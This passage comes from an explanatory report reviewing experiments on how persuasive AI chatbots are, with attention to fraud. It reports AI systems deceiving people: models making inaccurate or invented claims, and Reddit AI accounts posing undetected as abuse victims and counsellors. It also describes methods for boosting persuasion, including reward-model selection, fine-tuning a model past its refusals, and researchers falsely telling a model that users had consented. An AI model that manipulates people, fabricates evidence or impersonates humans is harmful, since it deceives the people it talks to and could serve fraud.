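| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

(The researchers give the first relative gain as 41%, but their own figures in points imply 48%.)

### Model size and post-training

Larger models were more persuasive when they had the same post-training, which follows training on raw text and shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same conversational post-training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train these models on raw text added about 1.8 points to how far they moved opinions. The smallest model moved opinions by 1.2 points, which could be chance, and the largest by 8.7.

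Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among the commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, though both of those models are thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points. Across all the conditions of the third experiment, the newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the older one, slightly more than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

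The comparison is rough because it extends a trend line a hundred times beyond the existing models and relies on outsiders' estimates of how large the commercial models are. Still, a developer can evidently make a model much more persuasive between two releases without making it larger, and perhaps without intending to.

### How a reward model chooses a reply

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their more successful method used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. They left the persuading model itself unchanged. At each turn of a new conversation, it drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model used the conversation so far to score each draft, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

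A rough formula shows what this selection can achieve. Suppose the drafts vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with how persuasive the drafts really are. The best of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the average, so:

expected gain per reply ≈ 1.63 × r × σ

If the drafts are nearly identical, σ is close to zero and even a perfect judge gains little by picking the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why commercial models gained so little, since their post-training may make their replies more consistent. Going from 12 to 20 drafts wouldn't help much either, because it raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87.

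The method made a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, match or exceed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The widely quoted gain of "as much as 51%" from post-training presumably refers to this model. It moved opinions by 5.9 points without the reward model, so a 51% gain would bring it to about 8.9 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4o in the same experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is a serious concern for fraud, but the small model relied on a much larger commercial model to judge its drafts, and the larger model had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need their own judging model and data to train it. A large scam operation might already have the data, because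 its chat logs record which conversations ended in a payment.

### Training on persuasive examples

The other method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The gain was 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

A later study suggests the opposite. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the same small Llama model that someone had modified to refuse far fewer requests. It still refused some requests to be persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. Next they trained it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to prefer the one that had moved readers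 more. The 835 American participants each read texts on ten political issues, which were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or the model from one of the three stages.

Training on the persuasive arguments raised the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a gain of about 73%. Adding the training on pairs raised it only to 0.185. Both stages used the same set of arguments, which may explain why the second added so little.

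The two studies may disagree about imitation because they started from different models. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model that could already hold a persuasive conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues used one that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites and had more room to improve. The 2026 result is the weaker evidence, partly because the researchers did not preregister the study. The effect of training also depended on what people thought beforehand, which violated an assumption of the planned analysis. And GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, which is odd given that a single message from GPT-4o moved British participants by 6 points.

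### Facts persuade better than psychological techniques

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on political persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before making an argument (known as deep canvassing). The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. These techniques may work better for a human canvasser, whose sympathy people are more likely to believe.

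The researchers then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The instructions that produced more claims also produced larger effects, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Claim density explained 44% of the differences in effect across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

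This is good evidence, but not proof, that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more authoritative. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

The later contest with expert persuaders adds some support. The AI lost its lead once its throughput was limited, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive. They could not tell why claims help. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

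Newer models seem to make more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given a persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 for the same prompt in the *Science* study. The newer model is the most likely reason, though the studies also differed in other ways.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the model's (r = 0.84). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

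The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points.

To estimate the effect of combining everything that makes a model persuasive, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose conditions should have been the most persuasive. The average effect in these was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the study.

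More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. False claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive, since the number of inaccurate claims did not predict a larger effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones.

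The researchers also told one model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. This did not make the model more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the contest with experts, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. A false claim may therefore persuade about as well as a true one, provided nobody checks it.

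Most of these political issues have some true evidence on each side, so a persuader can do well without lying, but a fraudster selling a fake investment has no such evidence. Sticking to the truth probably reduces persuasion much more when the conclusion is false, as it did when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the *Science* study and a study of voters published at about the same time, because they suggest that models persuade through evidence and argument, as people do. He expects people to stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy. People could well lose trust in a chatbot they use every day and sometimes catch making mistakes. But this offers less protection against fraud, because the victim may discover the lie only after the money has gone.

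### What remained after a month

The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment a month later. The effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, which is 36% of its original size. In a second set of conversations with GPT-4o, on a wider range of issues, 42% of the effect remained.

About half of the effect of GPT-4o's written message remained, at 3.0 points, so conversation had almost no advantage left. The estimates are imprecise, but the narrowing of the gap was statistically significant. A single conversation with a recruiter may therefore be little more persuasive in the long run than a good leaflet, though the study did not test whether further conversations would sustain the effect.

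### Does it help to know the person?

Using personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried three methods, which included giving the model a person's own explanation of their views and training models on details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for a larger effect. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Software assigned the topic and each participant's side. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the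 debate.

GPT-4 with the personal data raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such data. Without the data, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans, and humans given the data did no better than those without it. The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without (p = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, published as *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026), giving GPT-4 the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people in these debates, but doesn't establish that the data was the reason.

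The study's most quoted figure, 64.4%, is the 81.2% increase in odds converted to a probability. The odds ratio is 1.812, and 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If we compare someone who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data with someone who debated a human, and one was persuaded more than the other, there is a 64.4% chance that it was the person who debated GPT-4. The calculation leaves out ties. If, hypothetically, 40 of 100 such pairs were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21.

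The 64.4% figure is not the share of opponents GPT-4 persuaded, although Dalmiere and colleagues describe it as a "success rate". It also doesn't compare GPT-4 with and without personal data. The figure was converted from odds, and converting the uncertainty in those odds the same way gives a range of about 56% to 72%. GPT-4's average advantage over a human was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

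After the correction, the two studies hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in which GPT-4 used personal data, and their interval includes a gain as small as the one in the *Science* study. Personal data could also have really helped more in their debates, because GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more there than it does for a model that can offer 25 claims. In a longer conversation, a model can also learn what someone cares about from their replies, so a demographic profile adds less.

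Other experiments on personalisation have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a persuader with inaccurate data about its audience may do better with a generic appeal.

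Friendliness can also make a model less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people judged a flood-risk budget with the help of an AI assistant. Giving a neutral assistant either warmth or personal context alone made it less persuasive, possibly because people noticed that it was trying to persuade them. An assistant with both was as persuasive as the neutral one.

These experiments tested whether personal data makes an argument more convincing. Fraudsters also use personal data to impersonate someone the victim already trusts, such as a bank or an employer. A small effect on political opinions is weak evidence of how well that impersonation works.

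## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The human persuaders in most of these comparisons were ordinary survey participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought stronger human opponents for AI in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which covers four experiments run in Britain from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They posted the paper in June 2026 and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* when they revised it in November.

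In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten policies, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles, keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six were told to rely on facts and evidence, the instruction that worked best in the study of 707 political issues. The fourth experiment was about charitable donations.

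### Four kinds of human persuader

The researchers began with 132 people from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. These "random laypeople" had no time to prepare. They earned £12 an hour, and the top tenth won £10 each.

The researchers then held a tournament to find out whether some ordinary people are unusually persuasive. They took the idea from forecasting tournaments, in which a small group of "superforecasters" consistently beats everyone else. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive in each round advanced to the next. The researchers invited about the top tenth to compete against the AI, and 87 did.

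The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had competed for almost nine years on average. Four were world champions and eleven were continental champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, and everyone else had to use the same ones. They also had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research.

The last group consisted of 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

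The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters could also earn up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were relative to the AI:

bonus per conversation = £15 × (persuader's effect / AI's effect)

The debaters averaged about £8.50, which implies that they were a little over half as persuasive as the AI.

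| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

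The AI moved opinions by 12.9 points relative to the control group. Even its smallest lead, which was over the debaters, had a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Surprisingly, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who had practised for about three hours. Long experience may add little to a canvasser's persuasiveness, but it is more likely that much of their skill lies in tone of voice, timing and reading faces, which don't help in a text chat. The debaters were also outside their usual setting, since they train to persuade judges. None of these people had learned how persuasive they were. The debaters got no feedback on their practice conversations, and the tournament winners knew only that they had advanced. "Expert" here therefore means someone with a closely related skill. Nobody has yet found a group with years of practice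 and feedback in changing strangers' minds through 14-minute text chats.

### Was any individual better than the AI?

A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, counting twice any debater who took part in both. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments.

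This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Persuaders held an average of 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, which is too few to measure one person's skill precisely. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which makes a very high estimate unlikely. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. The experiments therefore contain no sign of a human who could match the AI, though such a rare person could exist among those who didn't take part.

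The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest with people who disagreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger with people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). Both patterns would suit a recruiter, who needs to persuade people who don't already agree.

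Some features of the experiments could have favoured the AI. In the first two, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with the AI. This would make the humans look less persuasive than they were if the people they had persuaded most were the ones who left. But only about 4% to 5% of persuadees overall left before giving a final rating, and the AI stayed ahead even when the researchers made worst-case assumptions about the missing ratings. The humans also often held several conversations in a row, which could have tired them, but they didn't become less persuasive as they went on.

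The chat interface is a more serious concern. It blocked copying and pasting, to stop people from using another AI's text, and it didn't let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A fraudster working from a prepared script could write much faster than these debaters did.

### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying the AI systems that beat them, and the second experiment gave debaters a similar chance. 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their own past conversations, including how far each one had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They then argued for the same policies again.

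After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But their effect on opinion rose by only about 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. With an effect of 9.7 points, the coached debaters were still the most persuasive humans in the study.

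The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own experiment, so the gap shrank by about a third, though some of the change could be chance. The table gives a smaller gap of 4.6 points for the uncoached debaters because it compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.

The result is decent evidence that experts can't catch up quickly by copying the AI, but it doesn't show what a year of daily practice would do. Eight hours is a short time to learn a new skill, especially for people with years of habits from competitive debating.

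### Making the AI write like a human

In the first experiment, the debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words and began its reply in less than a second. To test whether these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI restricted to roughly the debaters' length and pace, which aimed for an average of 51 words and waited an average of about 92 seconds.

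The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably write to a given length. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on its average so far:

next target = (51 − share of sample collected × average length so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words per message over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 words for the rest would bring its overall average to 51.

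The slower AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slower one by 4.2 points. Because the researchers assigned persuadees to the two versions at random, this is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much and how fast it writes. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the restricted version was both brief and slow.

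The AI wasn't more persuasive than a coached champion when both wrote the same amount at the same speed. This matters for fraud because an agent that sends 300 words within a second reveals that it isn't human. The people it tried to persuade rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one. An agent posing as a person may have to give up much of its advantage in each conversation to seem human. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and could hold many conversations at once.

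The AI's advantage also depends on how fast the exchange is. In a live chat, a person has perhaps a minute and a half to answer. By email, the same person could spend an hour gathering evidence and writing 300 words, and might do as well as the AI, whose advantage would then be the time it saves.

### Do the claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI fit more facts into a conversation. An automated system extracted every fact-checkable claim from the messages and searched the web to verify it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slower AI about 12.

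Several results fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered persuadees' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

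The 89% is less impressive than it looks because each data point is the average for a whole group, which hides most of the variation between conversations, and the calculation includes only four groups of humans. As in the study of 707 issues, the researchers never assigned the number of claims directly. Restricting length and speed also changes other things, such as how many objections a reply can answer and how much effort it seems to show.

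The number of claims also doesn't easily explain the coached debaters' results. Their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slower AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 had made it 4.2 points less persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, and the same proportional change in claims always had the same effect, the slower AI should have beaten the coached debaters by between 3 and 4 points. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or they had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

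Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones.

This evidence is correlational too, because nobody randomly assigned true claims to some conversations and false ones to others. Perhaps models make false claims when they are also being more specific or more confident, and the specific detail persuades people. The claims may also have been false in ways that hardly mattered, such as a slightly wrong percentage in an argument that would have been convincing with the right one. Costello and colleagues did randomly assign the side the model argued for in their conspiracy experiments, and the truth had no consistent advantage there either.

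The full conversations could help settle this, but the researchers have published only 24 examples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work, doesn't allow its transcripts to be shared. One reason is that someone could use conversations labelled by persuasiveness to train more persuasive models.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The petition experiments had found that opinions are a poor guide to action, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part and were paid £140 an hour. They were raising money for a cause their firm knew well, but had to do it by text.

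Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments, was the only model compared with the human persuaders. It was instructed to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves. After about ten minutes of conversation, the people being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity and keep the rest. The control group had the same choice after a chat about something else.

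The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. In other words, the AI brought in about 21p more per person than a neutral chat and the canvassers about 7p more. (The June version of the paper had 17.2 and 6.4 points, which is where the widely quoted "nearly 3x" comes from.)

A ratio of three to one is an unreliable summary of the result because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. In the June version, its interval ran from about 0 to 12.8 points. The ratio could be enormous if their true effect was close to zero, or less than two to one if it was near the top of that range. The absolute difference is more reliable. It was 10.8 points in June, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, and is 14.7 points in the revised figures.

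The June analysis also separated how many people gave from how much they gave. Compared with the canvassers, the AI got about 6 more people in every hundred to give, and the average gift among those who gave was about 13p larger. The distinction matters for assessing fraud because a fraudster first has to get a person who would pay nothing to pay something, and the AI's advantage there was fairly small.

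Persuadees also rated their partner on seven persuasion techniques. The AI scored higher on all of them, though its instructions mentioned only one. The largest differences were in helping people plan how they would act and in building from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings can't show which technique worked, because someone who has just given away most of their bonus may think well of everything their partner did.

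### Pennies from a windfall

Linch argues that the paper substantially overstates this result, because people were giving away fractions of a pound and may decide differently about larger sums. The objection is strong, since AppcoUK's figures work out at about £36.50 per donor, more than 36 times the most anyone could give in the experiment. The persuadees were also giving up a bonus they had only just received, whereas fraud victims lose money they have earned and may need.

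People give away windfalls very easily, but few would give most of their wages to a charity because of a social media post. In the two experiments on written appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. About 90% gave something in the first experiment and 77% in the second, where the average participant gave away 71% of the bonus.

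The same experiments also found a much smaller advantage for AI. Each participant read six posts of up to 280 characters, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people. In the first experiment, the human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. On average, each AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and each human post 12.7%. In the second, the writers were members of the public, and the ten most successful won $10 each. AI posts received 13.3% and human posts 10.5%. Both differences were statistically significant, but they were worth between a seventh and a third of a cent per post.

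The contrast with Save the Children has several possible causes. GPT-4.5 is an older model, the charities were competing for the same 10 cents, and none of the human writers was a professional fundraiser. The 280-character limit also removes the AI's advantage of being able to produce more text, much as the word limit did in the contest with the debaters. Together, the two studies suggest that AI has only a slight advantage in writing a short appeal and a much larger one in conversation, where it can keep giving reasons.

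The wording of an appeal also affects small and hypothetical donations. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment in which readers knew that an AI had written the appeal and said how many of 100 tokens they would donate. They offered 69.8 tokens when the AI fundraiser wrote in the first person and 44.8 when it wrote in the third. Changing the pronoun made a bigger difference than replacing a canvasser with Claude did in the £1 experiment, but the token experiment measured only what people said they would give.

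The £1 result is arguably still worth taking seriously. The stakes were equally low for the AI and the canvassers, so low stakes alone can't explain why the AI did better. The canvassers also had to win people over in a single conversation, which is how they normally work. It seems reasonable to expect the AI to keep some advantage with modest donations, such as £10 from a person who is already chatting online. People asked for their life savings have a reason to stop, sleep on it, ask a relative or call their bank. An advantage that depends on supplying many unchecked facts in ten minutes may not last if they do.

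### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees to answer the same questions again. About ten months had passed for most people in the first two experiments, and about five for those in the experiment with canvassers. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

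Most of the effect is probably lost early. If it faded at a steady rate, an effect that fell from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months would halve about every three and a half months. But in the study of 707 issues, GPT-4o's effect had shrunk by around 60% after one month. The remainder seems to fade more slowly.

The researchers retested the donation effect after about four and a half months by giving people a new £1 bonus and asking how much they wanted to donate to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group. A small effect may have remained, but the conversation evidently hadn't turned many people into lasting supporters.

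The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. The experiments also tested only one conversation about each issue. A recruiter could write every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, increase it, or annoy people enough that they leave.

### Who and what the experiments left out

The people being persuaded were volunteers who had agreed to a conversation and were paid about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never choose such a conversation may respond differently. Knowing that the partner is an AI might also make people less receptive, though the researchers cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

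All the conversations were in text. A human might do better on the phone or in person, where rapport and standing count for more, but the evidence for this is mixed. Studies cited by the researchers found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and that careful, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

The experiments also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who the researchers say may do better than the people they tested. For fraud, the missing salespeople matter most, because a good salesperson learns to find out what a customer can afford, handle their hesitation and get the payment before they change their mind, whereas a debater or canvasser usually makes a case and moves on.

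Finally, every persuader was a stranger to the person they tried to persuade. Much persuasion by text is between people who know each other, and a message from a friend can be unusually effective, so the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to someone the person already trusts. In a romance-baiting scam, though, the scammer starts as a stranger and spends weeks building that trust, and a 14-minute conversation is too short to show whether an AI would do this better than a human.

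## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far had volunteered, usually for pay. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million users, and did not tell anyone there that language models were writing the comments.

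On this forum, someone posts an opinion and asks others to argue against it. Every direct reply to the post has to challenge at least part of the opinion. Posters who reconsider because of a comment award its writer a delta (Δ). Deltas are rare. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, counts 11,643 of them in about a million comments from 2013 to 2015.

The researchers described their method and results in a short anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that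 had won deltas.

For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. The account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
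| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The percentiles compare each condition's success rate with the rates of individual users over the previous year. "All users" are people who wrote at least 30 comments in that year, and experts are those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. About 2% of the experts therefore did at least as well as the personalised accounts. A few humans could match the AI here, unlike in the contest with debaters and canvassers.

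Using personal data made little difference, as in the study of 707 political issues. The least persuasive model was the one trained on successful human comments, perhaps because imitating people brought it closer to their level.

### Invented identities

The accounts used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15, another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. The researchers had checked all of these comments for harm and approved them.

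Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI accounts' comments, which the forum's moderators had released. The account claimed an identity in 43% of them, a broad category that includes nationality and profession as well as trauma. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't link these tactics to deltas, so it isn't clear whether the false identities made the comments more persuasive.

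The invented identities matter for fraud regardless. Readers can look up a statistic they doubt, but they can't check a stranger's story about their childhood, and may feel cruel for questioning it. The researchers report that no user suspected the accounts of being AI. An operator with a language model can also invent a different person for every target at almost no cost.

The experiment was an easy test of a false identity, though. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never had to stay in character through a long exchange, as a romance scammer does for weeks. They also asked only for a delta, which users lose nothing by giving. The accounts were less successful at fooling Reddit itself than its users. A spokesperson said the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit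 to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The researchers also deceived their own model by telling it that the users had given informed consent. This false assurance was in the instructions for guessing users' personal details, which appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It worked as well as a similar assurance given to Claude in the paid quiz, which had been close to the truth.

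### The reaction

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The moderators objected that the accounts had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation. The moderators had helped other researchers who asked first, and they distinguished between observing users and manipulating them. The researchers admitted breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

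The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. A university official explained in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that this advice wasn't binding. When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It did give the lead researcher a formal warning.

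Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and stopped using the data. The university later distanced itself from the project, saying in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began.

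### What the deltas can show

The researchers excluded every post that someone later deleted, a decision that needs checking, but nobody else can rerun the analysis because they abandoned the data. They had commented on 1,061 posts by the time they wrote the summary but based the results on 478. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, this exclusion would have inflated the success rates.

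The deleted posts probably don't explain all of the AI's lead, but the sixfold advantage could be too high. If the three conditions were of equal size, their average success rate on the 478 remaining posts was 14.6%. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned a delta, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be about 6.6% (14.6% × 478 / 1,061), which is still more than twice the human rate.

The comparison with ordinary users also favors the AI, because the human figure includes every direct reply, however hasty, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The ranking among experts is a fairer test, and the AI still came near the top. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls, so some of the posters who rewarded the AI may not have been people.

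A delta also doesn't have to mean that someone changed sides. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from qualified positions and from concessions that the other person made a good point. In the Zurich researchers' own illustration of the forum, a user who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awarded a delta to a commenter for raising factors the user had ignored, which is not the same as giving up the idea.

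People who ask strangers to argue them out of a view are presumably easier to persuade than most. This inflates the success rates of both the AI and the human commenters, so it distorts the comparison between them less. But it makes the 18% figure useless for estimating how many people would respond to an unsolicited message from a fraudster or a recruiter. The experiment gives better evidence that AI accounts can pass as people, since they did so for four months in a forum where users read arguments closely.

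### OpenAI's test on the same forum

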